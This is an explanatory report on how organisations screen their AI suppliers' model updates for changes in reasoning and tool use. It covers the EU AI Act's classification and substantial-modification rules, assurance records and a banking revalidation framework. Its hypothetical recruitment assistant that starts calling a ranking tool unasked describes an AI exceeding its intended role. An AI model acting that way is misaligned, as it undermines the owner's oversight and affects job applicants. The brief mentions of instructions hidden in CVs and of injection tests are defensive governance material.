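# Screening AI suppliers' model updates for material changes in reasoning and tool use

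## What a supplier's update can change, and what classification and assurance cover

Most organisations that use AI pay a supplier such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to use a model that the supplier makes and runs on its own machines. They build a system around that model, such as an assistant for customers or a program that reads invoices. From time to time the supplier ships an update, meaning any change on its side that can alter how the model behaves.

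Screening means deciding how an update affects decisions the organisation made earlier. Before launch, the organisation responsible for the system (the "system owner") will usually have given it a classification, the risk category that determines which duties and controls apply. The owner will also have gathered assurance, the test results and other evidence that the system is fit for its job. Both are based on the recorded behaviour of the old version, the baseline. An update is a material change if its size or nature requires the owner to reconsider the classification or the assurance.

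### How a system on a supplied model works

A hypothetical company that hires a lot of people has built a recruitment assistant on a supplier's model. The assistant summarises job applications for a human recruiter. It has four tools, which let it read files, search, rank candidates and draft rejection emails.

A model by itself only turns text into more text. So when a recruiter asks about a vacancy, the company's software sends the model standing instructions, the recruiter's request, and a description of each tool with the inputs it takes. Many models first work through the problem in writing. That text, or the supplier's summary of it, is the reasoning trace. The model then either answers or writes out a tool call, for instance "read file" plus the name of a CV. The company's software runs the call and returns the result as text. The model reads it, reasons again, and calls another tool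 or stops. One vacancy can take dozens of these rounds.

In this loop, the company decides which tools exist and what each one may do, while the model picks which of them to call, in what order and with what inputs (its tool selection). If the company's code holds every rejection email until a recruiter presses send, no change to the model can get around that. But if the assistant has avoided ranking candidates only because the old version seldom called that tool, the company never had a control preventing it. The supplier can change that behaviour without changing the company's code. This matters more for consequential tools, such as ranking and drafting rejections, whose use affects people, than for reading and searching, which only bring in information.

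### What an update can touch

The most obvious update is a new set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. New weights can change all of the model's behaviour at once, including the wording of its summaries, the length of its reasoning and its choice of tools.

The layer below the weights is the serving software, which runs them on the supplier's hardware. If the supplier runs the same weights at lower numerical precision, or changes how the software turns the model's text into a tool call, some outputs will differ even though the model and its name are unchanged.

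Safety filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block some of them. A filter can also change which model answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a documentation page for a model released in June 2026, points developers to a way to retry a refused request on another Claude model. For the later Fable 5.1, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as valid fallbacks. If the recruitment company has turned on such a fallback and the supplier tightens its biology filter, an older model that the company never tested could handle a virologist's application.

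An update can also change default settings, most importantly the default reasoning effort, which is how much the model reasons before it acts if the owner hasn't specified an amount. A lower default makes replies cheaper and faster, but the model may skip a check it used to make. Owners can guard against this fairly easily by setting the effort explicitly.

Whether a change reaches the owner depends partly on the model name in the owner's code. A pinned version is a name meant to keep pointing to one fixed version, while an alias is a name the supplier may redirect to a newer one. The two are easy to confuse. Anthropic states that since its 4.6 generation even a name without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, stands for a single fixed snapshot, whose weights and configuration it does not update. But claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot. Anthropic told developers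 in *The next generation of Claude Models* (2025) that it typically moved aliases within a week of a new release, and recommended specific versions for production use.

Anthropic's commitment concerns weights and configuration. The system owner has to ask whether a given supplier's promise also extends to the serving software or a filter in front of the model.

Suppliers announce some updates but not others. OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for 6 August 2026 records an update to the snapshot behind the alias "chat-latest". On 28 May, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, in ChatGPT and for developers, under the same model name. In announced updates like these, the name in the customer's code stays the same, but the supplier publishes a dated notice. A silent update comes with no notice. In a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, one user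 complained that some aliases had been updated silently, but this is only the user's claim.

An owner on an alias may get fair warning of a change, and pinning a version does not rule out a silent one if the supplier alters something around the weights. Owners also can't assume that a change in behaviour will count as the kind that calls for special notice. OpenAI's API reference, in a copy hosted by Apidog, classes changes in how a model responds to prompts between snapshots as backwards-compatible. That is reasonable in the programmer's sense, since the customer's software keeps running, but it is little help to the owner of a recruitment assistant that has started ranking people. In the same passage, OpenAI advises customers to pin versions and run their own evaluations.

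Pinning also lets the owner choose when to move to a new version only until the supplier retires the pinned one. Anthropic gives 9 June 2027, a year after release, as the earliest retirement date for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company notified developers using older image models on 2 June 2026 that it would remove those models on 1 December, about six months later.

### Classification under the EU AI Act

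The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk: unacceptable (banned), high, limited, and minimal or none. The heaviest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems. The Commission's examples of these include CV-sorting software for recruitment.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page reproduces the rule that sets two routes into the high-risk category. The first covers AI that is a safety component of a product under the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, where the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas ranging from biometrics to the administration of justice. One area is employment, which includes analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Classification depends on the system's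 intended purpose, so how well a system ranks candidates does not affect its category.

Article 6(3) lets some Annex III systems out again, provided they pose no significant risk of harm. At least one of four conditions has to hold:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work a human has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
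- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment that Annex III covers.

But an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, however modest its task. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work or their reliability.

The recruitment company has classified its assistant as preparatory. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, address what counts as preparatory. The draft is not law, and details may change, since the Commission released it for feedback before adopting a final version.

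The European Commission reads the exception narrowly. A preparatory task comes before the real assessment and has very little effect on it. The standard examples are indexing, searching and linking documents. Output can qualify if it gives the human general background, but not if it evaluates the particular case or recommends what to do about it. In recruitment, a system that only sorts degrees into standard categories can be exempt, as can one that organises CV information in a database for recruiters to search. (The draft calls the database a narrow procedural task but cites the point on preparatory tasks, presumably by mistake.) Systems that produce suitability scores, rankings or shortlists are high-risk, even if recruiters are free to override them. Adding a human check does not by itself lower a system's risk class. The Commission would also judge linked components, including agentic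 setups, as one system, so an exempt summariser connected to a ranking tool can lose its exemption if the combination influences who gets hired.

On that reading, the company's label was already weak before any update. The company could argue that the assistant's written purpose is to summarise, that the recruiter reads every application, and that the ranking tool is an extra hardly anyone uses. But the company installed that tool and described it to the model, which makes it hard to call ranking unintended. Ranking candidates by suitability also looks a lot like profiling, which would rule out the exception altogether. A careful owner would remove the tool or accept the high-risk label. The case keeps the tool to show that such a classification depends on the model's behaviour, since the assistant looks preparatory only as long as the model does not rank candidates.

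Removing the tool would not fully solve the problem either. Without calling any tool, a new version could begin to add evaluations, such as "strong fit for the role", to facts from the file, such as "ten years of nursing experience".

A company that claims an exemption must still document, before launch, the system's intended purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which condition exempts it, and why it does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment and can fine a company that misclassified its system to escape the rules. Article 6 sets no date for reviewing the assessment. The Act has a test of "substantial modification" for high-risk systems, roughly an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose, but the owner of an exempt system has to notice for itself when its documented reasons no longer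 hold.

The owner of an exempt system may also have less information and technical access for noticing a change. The Act entitles the provider of a high-risk system (its term for whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name) to a written agreement with the model's supplier, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. That rule doesn't cover exempt systems, so their owners get whatever they negotiated.

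None of the high-risk duties applies yet. According to the law firm Cobalt, they were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service keeps current.

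Under the transition rules, a high-risk system already in service before the date its obligations apply generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the recruitment assistant turns out to be high-risk after all, a supplier's update in 2028 could bring it under the Act, depending on whether a new model counts as a significant change in design.

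### Assurance

Assurance is more a way of keeping records than a legal category. The owner makes a claim about the system, attaches the evidence for it, and notes which version produced that evidence. The AI Act requires something similar for high-risk systems, whose technical documentation must demonstrate that they comply. Owners of other systems often keep such records because a customer, an insurer or their own management wants to see them.

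For the recruitment assistant, part of the file might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence from the old version | What an update could do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries include every qualification the job advert asks for | Recruiters compared a sample of summaries with the full applications | New weights or a lower reasoning effort could drop details |
| The assistant does not rank candidates unasked | Logs of tool calls from a trial period | The new version could call the ranking tool more readily |
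| Summaries do not vary with the applicant's apparent sex | Tests on pairs of applications that differ only in the name | Changed reasoning could treat the pairs differently |
| No rejection email goes out without a recruiter's approval | The company's code holds every draft | Nothing, so long as the company leaves its code alone |

The email claim rests on the company's own code, so it still holds after a change of model. The other three claims rest on observations of one version. Those observations were good evidence about that version, but they support only a reasonable guess about its successor. How good the guess is depends on how much the supplier changed, which the owner often cannot see. The version therefore belongs in the record, because without it nobody can tell later which claims have lost their support.

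Even the email claim covers less than it seems to. A recruiter who used to write rejections personally, and now gets a stack of finished drafts each morning, may approve them faster than anyone intended, even if the code works exactly as the company described.

### The update arrives

Now the supplier ships a new version of the model that scores better than the old one on the tests the supplier publishes. To know whether its classification still holds, the company has to check that the assistant is still doing a preparatory task and not profiling anyone. It has to check its assurance separately, by asking whether the evidence in the file still supports the claims now that the model has changed.

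An update can change the answer to one of these questions but not the other. Suppose the new version writes shorter summaries and sometimes leaves out a professional licence. The assistant's task is still preparatory, but the company's claim that the summaries are complete is now false. Or suppose the summaries are flawless, but the new version ranks the applicants before summarising them and puts the strongest at the top of the recruiter's screen. The assistant would do at least as well as before on every check of summary quality. But it would now be evaluating candidates, which is a high-risk use, and the company would have no evidence of how well or how fairly it ranks them, because the company never claimed that it ranked them.

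## The view that every update should trigger revalidation

The recruitment company's simplest option is to treat the new version as an untested component. It would take the assistant offline, stop relying on the old results, and bring the assistant back only when the new version has passed the full set of tests.

The case for revalidating after every update is that the company's existing evidence is about a version it no longer runs, which is true even if the new version is no worse. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, grants that rapid releases sometimes make a use of AI impractical, but denies that they make evidence about the old model count as evidence about the new one.

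Knowing that two models belong to the same family is a poor substitute for testing them. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested two existing methods for having a model grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, using the same instructions on successive Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models. With one method, GPT-4o Mini gave exactly the same grade as human assessors in 55.8% of cases on a 2019 test set, but GPT-5 Mini did so in only 35.6%. With the other method, the same switch raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. An owner who tested the switch with only the second method would have missed the drop with the first, although an update within a single generation might change results much less.

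### A rule without waivers

The most detailed version of this view comes from banking. Banks keep an inventory of the models they use, sort them by risk and validate them, a practice called model risk management. It assumes that a model stays the same until somebody at the bank changes it. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, argue that AI agents (systems that choose and carry out their own steps) break this assumption, because a supplier can change the underlying model without setting off the bank's own change control. Their rule for a new model version has four steps:

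1. The bank suspends the affected agent immediately.
2. It discards the agent's baseline, which in this framework is an average of recorded reasoning traces used to measure drift.
3. It validates the agent again and builds a new baseline.
4. It reinstates the agent only if the agent passes.

Nobody may waive the rule for agents in the top two of three risk tiers.

For a top-tier agent, validation includes attacks that plant malicious instructions in its inputs, tests of extreme values for every tool input, and at least 500 reasoning traces. People must read at least a tenth of those traces and mark them as acceptable. A second-tier agent needs 200 traces, and a lowest-tier agent needs only to pass a check on its outputs. The bank must also validate an agent after changing its instructions. This makes the rule for suppliers look less extreme, since it would be odd to retest an agent after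 rewording a paragraph of its instructions but not after replacing its underlying model.

The bank still has to notice that the version has changed. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's design, the bank's software queries the supplier's system, every hour for top-tier agents. This works only if the supplier's system reports the change. In September 2026, according to *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), a supplier retired the weights behind a model called V4 Flash and began sending requests for that name to a successor. The supplier published a notice, but nothing visible to a caller changed. A bank relying on hourly queries could have kept running an agent it should have suspended.

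The principle also applies to more than new weights. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) counts filters, caching and the routing of requests as part of the configuration that a reliability test covers. An owner who applied the principle fully would revalidate after a change to any of these, but may never learn that a change was made.

### How agents get their tier

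Narayanan and Nagaraj score each agent on three things, including impact (I) and autonomy (A). Impact runs from 1 to 10 and measures the worst financial or operational harm a wrong output could cause. An agent that only looks up information gets 1, one whose recommendations go to a human with authority to act on them gets 5, and one that can write to a trading system without human confirmation gets 10. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions.

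The tool score (T) adds up a weight for every tool registered for the agent, whether or not the model ever calls it:

| What the tool does | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 | Querying the bank's data warehouse |
| Reads external data | 1.0 | Fetching market prices |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 | Writing a draft |
| Makes irreversible changes | 5.0 | Executing a trade |

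The total stops at 20, however many tools the agent has. The risk score is then:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in Tier 1, those from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

The trade execution agent in the example inventory has an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and a tool score of 13. Its total score is 0.6 × (10 × 5) + 0.4 × 13 = 35.2, which puts it in Tier 1.

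The cap stops many harmless tools from inflating an agent's score. Another agent in the inventory indexes logs and documents using 60 internal read-only tools. Its raw tool score is 30, which the cap cuts to 20. With an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1, it scores 1.2 + 8 = 9.2 and stays in Tier 3. If the formula simply added impact times autonomy to the raw tool score, the agent would score 32 and rank near the top.

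Narayanan and Nagaraj show that tools can add at most 8 points to an agent's score, which is too little to reach Tier 2 from zero. This is weaker than their claim to have proved that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier. An agent with an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 4 already has 12 points, and twenty internal read-only tools add 4 more, which puts it in Tier 2. The cap of 20 is also a value they picked for their simulation, and they say a real institution would have to set it from its own data.

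### When one agent feeds another

Revalidating agents one at a time can miss problems that pass between them. If an agent fails validation, every agent that uses its output may be working from bad data, but those agents can still pass when tested in isolation.

Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore draw the inventory as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. Their rule blocks an agent if any agent upstream of it, however far back, has failed or is blocked. Every blocked agent therefore has a failed or blocked agent upstream, and because the graph has no loops, tracing the blocks back always leads to an agent that failed. So the rule stops everything downstream of a failure and nothing else. Where real agents do form loops, the framework treats each pass as a separate agent and limits the number of passes. The rule doesn't use an agent's own risk score, because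 the riskiest agents could then never run.

They tested this on an inventory of 17 imaginary bank agents with 15 links between them. When they made the trade execution agent fail, the rule blocked six others: one that monitors position limits, one that calculates exposure to trading partners, one that sends alerts about limit breaches, and three low-risk agents that fetch data or format reports. The other ten kept running, including three in the top tier.

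The simulation used only synthetic data and no language model. The number six follows from the links that Narayanan and Nagaraj drew, so the simulation confirms that their code implements their rule. A bank can't use it to estimate how often failures spread in practice. It also doesn't include a supplier's update, so it doesn't test the rule about new versions.

A practical worry is that two of the six blocked agents monitor trading limits. The bank would lose both just after its trading agent had failed, while it might still hold the positions that agent had taken.

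An upstream change can also cause trouble without any failure. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B suggests anaesthetic doses and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk. System C monitors patients on the ward and uses System A's rating to set its alarm thresholds, which are tighter for high-risk patients and looser for low-risk ones. System D helps allocate beds and plan discharges, partly using System C's output.

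The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. But Systems B and C passed their tests with the old scores. If the old System A overstated the risk for elderly patients, System C would have monitored them closely, and the extra caution might have made up for some weakness in its alarms. The new System A correctly gives many of these patients a lower rating, so System C would loosen its thresholds and some alarms would come later, even though nobody has changed System C.

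This is a good argument for retesting after an update, but it also exposes a gap in the banking rule. The hospital would revalidate System A, which would pass because it has improved. The blocking rule applies only when a system fails, so Systems B and C would keep running on inputs outside the range they were tested on. To catch the problem, the hospital would have to retest every downstream system with the new scores, which is much more work than retesting the part that changed.

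Retraining the downstream systems might not solve the problem either. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) describes cases where a better upstream model makes a downstream model worse even after retraining. The improved output can be too complex for a simple downstream model to use, or can require more training data than the downstream model's owner has.

Ordinary products also contain chains like this. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, describes how a single question from a user may pass through separate model calls that check it for safety, classify it, rewrite it, answer it and format the answer. The guide calls for revalidating each step when the model changes.

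### What the rule costs

Suppliers release models quickly. The release tracker *OpenAI API models*, on endoflife.date, lists GPT-6.1 Sol as released on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, seven weeks later. If a bank ran all ten of the simulation's Tier 1 and Tier 2 agents on one model, each update would require 3,200 new reasoning traces, and people would have to read at least 320 of them. At 15 minutes per trace, that is two weeks' work for one person, not counting the attack and tool tests. A large bank could do that every seven weeks, but the recruitment company probably couldn't do it for long if it had several such systems.

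The running costs of full retests are a problem for researchers too. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, studied small programs that tell a model where to zoom in on a screenshot before it clicks. A full retest of one program took two to four model requests per task, and the team had to shrink its study because the budget was far smaller than planned. The study covered two switches to a larger Claude model. No program detectably went from helpful to harmful or the reverse in either switch, although some effects moved by several percentage points. Having the new model reread stored screenshots, at one request per task, led to decisions at least as good as those from more expensive partial retests.

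Zhang and colleagues are careful not to conclude from this that full retests are a waste of money. No result flipped, so their data can't show what an owner loses by skipping a retest when one does.

Owners can avoid part of the cost. Pinning a version lets them skip some releases and test a new model while the old one keeps working, so they don't need to suspend anything. Reynolds points out that an update reopens only the claims it affects. Owners can often reuse the task definitions, reference answers and scoring method, and spend the money on running the new version through them.

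But suppliers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to *AI Assurance*. The recommended replacement can also change while an owner is still testing. In its June 2026 retirement notice, OpenAI recommended gpt-image-2 to users of the older image model gpt-image-1-mini. OpenAI released two newer image models on 4 November, and its later retirement table recommends those. An owner who had spent the summer validating gpt-image-2 would have had less than four weeks to validate one of the new models before the 1 December deadline. An owner who runs out of time is left with no service if the rule allows no waivers.

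Security fixes are harder still to handle under this rule. Suppose an update makes the recruitment assistant's model better at ignoring instructions that applicants have hidden in their CVs. While the company tests the update, it can either keep running the version with the known weakness or switch the assistant off. It can't run the new version under tight limits for a week, even if that would be the safest way to keep the service going.

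Bank supervisors sometimes allow that option. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued in April 2026, says validation generally comes before first use. But it accepts that an urgent business need may justify using a model earlier, if the bank explains the model's limitations to the people affected and adds suitable controls. The guidance isn't binding and excludes generative and agentic AI, so it is only an analogy here. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, does cover AI and takes effect in May 2027. It says a modified model should be reviewed to an extent that depends on its risk rating, and that a bank may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate. Narayanan and Nagaraj take a stricter position than either document.

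Delaying an update also does harm when the new model is better. In the grading study by Yu and colleagues, the move from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 introduced new errors at a rate of 6.7%, but with the same method, exact agreement with human assessors rose from 23% to 36% on one test set and from 24% to 41% on the other. An owner who refused the update because of the new errors would have kept a much worse grader. In CERRE's hospital example, elderly patients would go on getting less accurate risk scores until the retesting was finished. CERRE warns against reading the AI Act's test of substantial modification so broadly that companies stop improving their systems for fear of new obligations. Its series of papers received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter duties, but the hospital example shows that the concern is real.

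### Whether tiers keep the burden down

Even if only the riskier agents face the rule in full, that includes 10 of the 17 agents in the simulated bank. The bank could waive revalidation for the seven agents in the lowest tier, but six of them depend on Tier 2 agents and would have no new input while those were suspended. Only the document indexer, which has 60 tools, could keep working normally.

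A real company with dozens of unconnected, low-risk assistants would gain far more from the tiers than this invented bank does. But the simulation understates the disruption an update could cause. One failure stopped only six other agents because the remaining ten didn't depend on the agent that failed. If all the agents run on the same supplier's model, an update suspends every agent in the top two tiers on the same day.

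The tiers may also exempt the wrong systems. Scoring the recruitment assistant takes some guesswork. Its impact is about 5, because a recruiter makes the decision after seeing its output. If the recruiter also approves every action, its autonomy is 1. If reading and searching count 0.5 each, and ranking and drafting 2.5 each, its tool score is 6. The assistant then scores 3 + 2.4 = 5.4, well within Tier 3. Even with an autonomy of 4, it would score only 14.4 and remain in Tier 3. The company could therefore waive revalidation for a system that EU law treats as high-risk once it starts ranking people. One reason is that the formula counts financial or operational harm, and unfairly rejecting a good applicant may cost the company very little.

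The score wouldn't change even if the new version started ranking, because the company would have registered the same tools as before. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) makes the general point that an agent's documented use can lag behind what it does, and suggests ratings that change with observed behaviour.

So the reply only partly succeeds. Tiers can spare an owner a lot of testing on simple, isolated systems, but they don't help with retirement deadlines or urgent fixes in the top two tiers, where an outage is likely to do the most harm and the rule allows no exceptions. The argument about evidence shows that an owner shouldn't present results from the old version as if they described the new one, but it doesn't show that every update calls for a suspension and a full set of tests.

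*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI in robots, proposes the less drastic step of analysing the likely impact of every change relevant to safety. Minor changes may then need only a few targeted tests, while a change in core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system. It is hard for an owner of a supplied model to decide which updates are minor when the supplier hasn't said what it changed.

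## The view that updates within limits assessed in advance need no new assessment

An owner that has already decided which results it will accept doesn't need to know what the supplier changed. Before launch, the recruitment company would write down how much the assistant's behaviour may change before the system needs a new assessment. It would then test each new version against those limits. If the results fell within them, the earlier assessment would stand and the new version would go live.

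The company still has to run tests after each update, but it can skip the rest of the assessment: reviewing the risks, agreeing on how many errors are tolerable, rewriting the documentation and getting it signed.

### Why decide early

For the recruitment assistant, the limits might look like this:

- At least 94% of test summaries include every qualification the job advert asks for.
- That figure differs by no more than two points between applications with typically male and typically female names.
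- The assistant never calls the ranking tool in a test unless a recruiter has asked for a ranking.
- The list of tools, their permissions and the hold on rejection emails stay as they are.

The company measures the new version and reuses only its earlier judgement about which results are good enough. Reynolds's point that results from an old model aren't evidence about a new one is therefore no objection to this view.

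It is also better to make that judgement early. A company that picks its threshold after seeing the new version's results, a week before the supplier retires the old version, will be tempted to pick one that the new version passes. Deciding early would also let the company install a security fix as soon as the tests were finished, without taking the assistant offline for a full revalidation.

### The EU test for a substantial modification

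EU law already contains a version of this idea. Before a provider puts a high-risk system into service, it must carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure for demonstrating that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. A later change calls for a new assessment only if it is a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines the term, and CERRE's paper on evolving AI systems analyses the definition in detail. All of the following must hold:

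1. Someone changes the system after the provider has placed it on the market or put it into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
3. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

It can even be unclear when a modified system has been deployed. Companies often try a new version on randomly chosen users of a live service before releasing it to everyone. CERRE points out that this could count as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system, and deployment could trigger the rules on substantial modification.

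The condition about foresight is the legal basis for setting limits in advance. But the definition doesn't settle how precisely the provider must have foreseen the change, which causes most of the difficulty with supplied models.

The high-risk requirements cover risk management, data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A change only has to "affect" compliance with them, which is broader than worsening it. In CERRE's reading, a change in behaviour can matter if the system then meets a requirement "to a different degree", so a large improvement might count.

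CERRE assumes that changing a system's purpose from one use listed in Annex III to another is substantial. It finds expansion within a single listed use harder to judge. One of its examples is a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs and then uses it for every vacancy in the company.

#### Systems that keep learning

Under the fourth paragraph of *Article 43*, as reproduced by the European Commission, a substantially modified high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment even if it stays with its current user. For systems that continue to learn after launch, changes are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Lawmakers amended Article 43 in July 2026, but the marked-up version on artificialintelligenceact.eu still has the same rule at the start of the fourth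 paragraph.

The exception is little help to an owner whose supplier replaces the model. The European Commission's page *Recital 128*, which gives the rule's explanatory text, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A supplied model doesn't usually do that, because its weights stay fixed until the supplier ships new ones.

Recital 128 is also stricter than the definition in Article 3(23). It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a change of operating system as an example. Replacing the model seems at least as drastic. The recital exempts changes determined in advance only in learning systems, while the definition excludes foreseen changes in any system.

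The definition doesn't limit advance planning to learning systems. One could argue that the lawmakers' special rule for those systems implies such a limit, since they wouldn't otherwise have needed it, but a recital only helps to interpret a law and can't override its articles. CERRE also treats advance planning and the learning exception as separate routes, so a model swap may escape the rules under either one. An owner of a supplied model will nearly always depend on having anticipated the swap.

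#### The older test for products

The AI Act's concept comes from EU product law. CERRE reproduces three criteria for when a modified product counts as new from the Commission's Blue Guide, a 2022 notice on how to apply that law. First, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not cover. Second, the nature of the hazard must have changed or the level of risk must have increased. Third, someone must make the product available or put it into service.

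Suppose an update makes the recruitment assistant more accurate and changes nothing else. Under the Blue Guide, the modified product isn't new, because the update creates no hazard and raises no risk. Under the AI Act's wording, the provider would instead have to show that it foresaw the update, or argue that a system which meets a requirement by a wider margin complies just as it did before. That common-sense argument seems reasonable to me, but the definition doesn't settle whether it is correct.

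The Blue Guide also allows software updates to count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. The guide isn't binding, but CERRE notes that the EU's new Machinery Regulation will turn a similar definition into law from January 2027.

### What a new assessment has to repeat

According to CERRE, the Blue Guide lets a provider skip tests and new documents for anything an update does not affect, even when the update is substantial. The provider updates the technical documentation only where the change affects it.

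For most uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Under Article 43, only biometric systems on that list may need an independent body to do it. If the recruitment company accepted the high-risk label, its own staff would therefore complete any new assessment.

The no-repeat rule saves the least testing when the change is a new model. In the recruitment company's file, only the claim about rejection emails could be kept without new tests. The rule saves more when the change is narrow, such as a filter that blocks a few more questions about biology, but the owner still needs some reason to believe the rest of the system is unaffected. If the update is unannounced or poorly described, the owner may have to run a small sample of every test to find out.

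### When a vendor swaps the model

CERRE applies the test to a retailer that buys a high-risk system for screening job applications. The vendor later replaces the system's underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects how accurately the system predicts. CERRE says that whether the swap is substantial depends on what the initial assessment anticipated.

An invented example shows how much depends on the vendor's first assessment. Suppose the old version agreed with a panel of experienced recruiters on 82% of test applications and the new one agrees on 91%, but the difference in accuracy between male and female applicants grows from two percentage points to five. Each row below describes this same update with a different first assessment.

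| What the first assessment contained | Is the swap substantial? |
|---|---|
| Tests of one named model version, and nothing about successors | Probably, because the vendor did not foresee the swap and accuracy is one of the requirements |
| A sentence reserving the right to update the model, without limits or tests | Probably, because the vendor named the change but never assessed it |
| Permission to use newer models if accuracy stays above 80% | Arguable, because the vendor foresaw the gain in accuracy but not the wider gap between men and women |
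| The same permission, provided the gap also stays below three points | Probably, because the result is outside the vendor's own limits |

If the gap had stayed at two points, the plan in the last row would probably have covered the swap. The vendor could then have installed a much better model without a new conformity assessment, which is how this approach is supposed to work.

A hurried vendor is most likely to rely on the second row. The wording of Article 3(23) alone might allow it, since the vendor did in some sense foresee an update, but that reading would make the test meaningless. For learning systems, Recital 128 requires the provider to have both determined and assessed the changes in advance, and it would be strange to require less of a vendor that replaces the whole model.

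CERRE sees the scope of a provider's initial assessment as a strategic choice. A broader assessment takes more work at the start but leaves the provider and its customers with less to reassess after each update.

The example also assumes that the vendor decides when to change the model. If the vendor's code uses an alias, the model's supplier decides. Under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Read literally, the article could make the supplier of a general-purpose model responsible for every recruitment tool that its updates substantially modify, including tools it may not know exist. The lawmakers can hardly have intended this, and a vendor would be unwise to rely on that reading. Pinning the model version at least leaves the decision to the company that wrote the limits.

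As long as the recruitment company treats its assistant as exempt, it has no conformity assessment to compare an update with, so it cannot apply the test of substantial modification. CERRE describes this gap for general-purpose systems and others outside the high-risk category. The company can still set limits in advance by adding them to the document explaining the exemption. The limit on unrequested rankings would be the most important, because the exemption depends on it.

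### CERRE's criteria and the missing guidelines

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the rules on substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 96* page shows that this duty remained in the law after the July 2026 amendments. The draft guidelines of May 2026 don't fulfil it. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft deals only with whether a system is high-risk, with guidance on compliance to follow. In June, CERRE still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming, and the Commission does not appear to have published them by early December.

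CERRE has suggested what they should contain. Under its proposal, a change is likely to affect compliance if it does any of the following:

- It adds functions that create new or greater risks.
- It significantly affects how well the system performs its task.
- It significantly affects other required qualities, such as bias, robustness or interpretability.

CERRE would add numerical thresholds where feasible, and lists of changes that usually do and do not qualify. It would also sort changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system (such as its tools and instructions), safeguards such as filters, or the organisation (such as who supervises the system). A supplier's update can change the first three without any decision by the owner.

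These criteria would help with the recruitment assistant. The company would have to look at both a drop in complete summaries, which concerns the assistant's task, and a growing difference between men and women, which concerns bias. But their application depends on what "significantly" means, and CERRE proposes no figures. It lists a vendor's model swap among the cases that the Commission's guidelines should settle.

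CERRE also recommends keeping routine updates outside the regime as a rule. According to the paper, the companies that supported its series, including Apple and Microsoft, bear no responsibility for its contents, and regulators and civil society groups also discussed the drafts. The corporate support is a stronger reason for caution about this recommendation than about the paper's legal analysis, which is easy to check against the Act, because the recommendation depends on a judgement about how much reassessment is too much.

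### How other regimes treat updates

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. The Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* describes the guidance as non-binding, with 67 practical examples.

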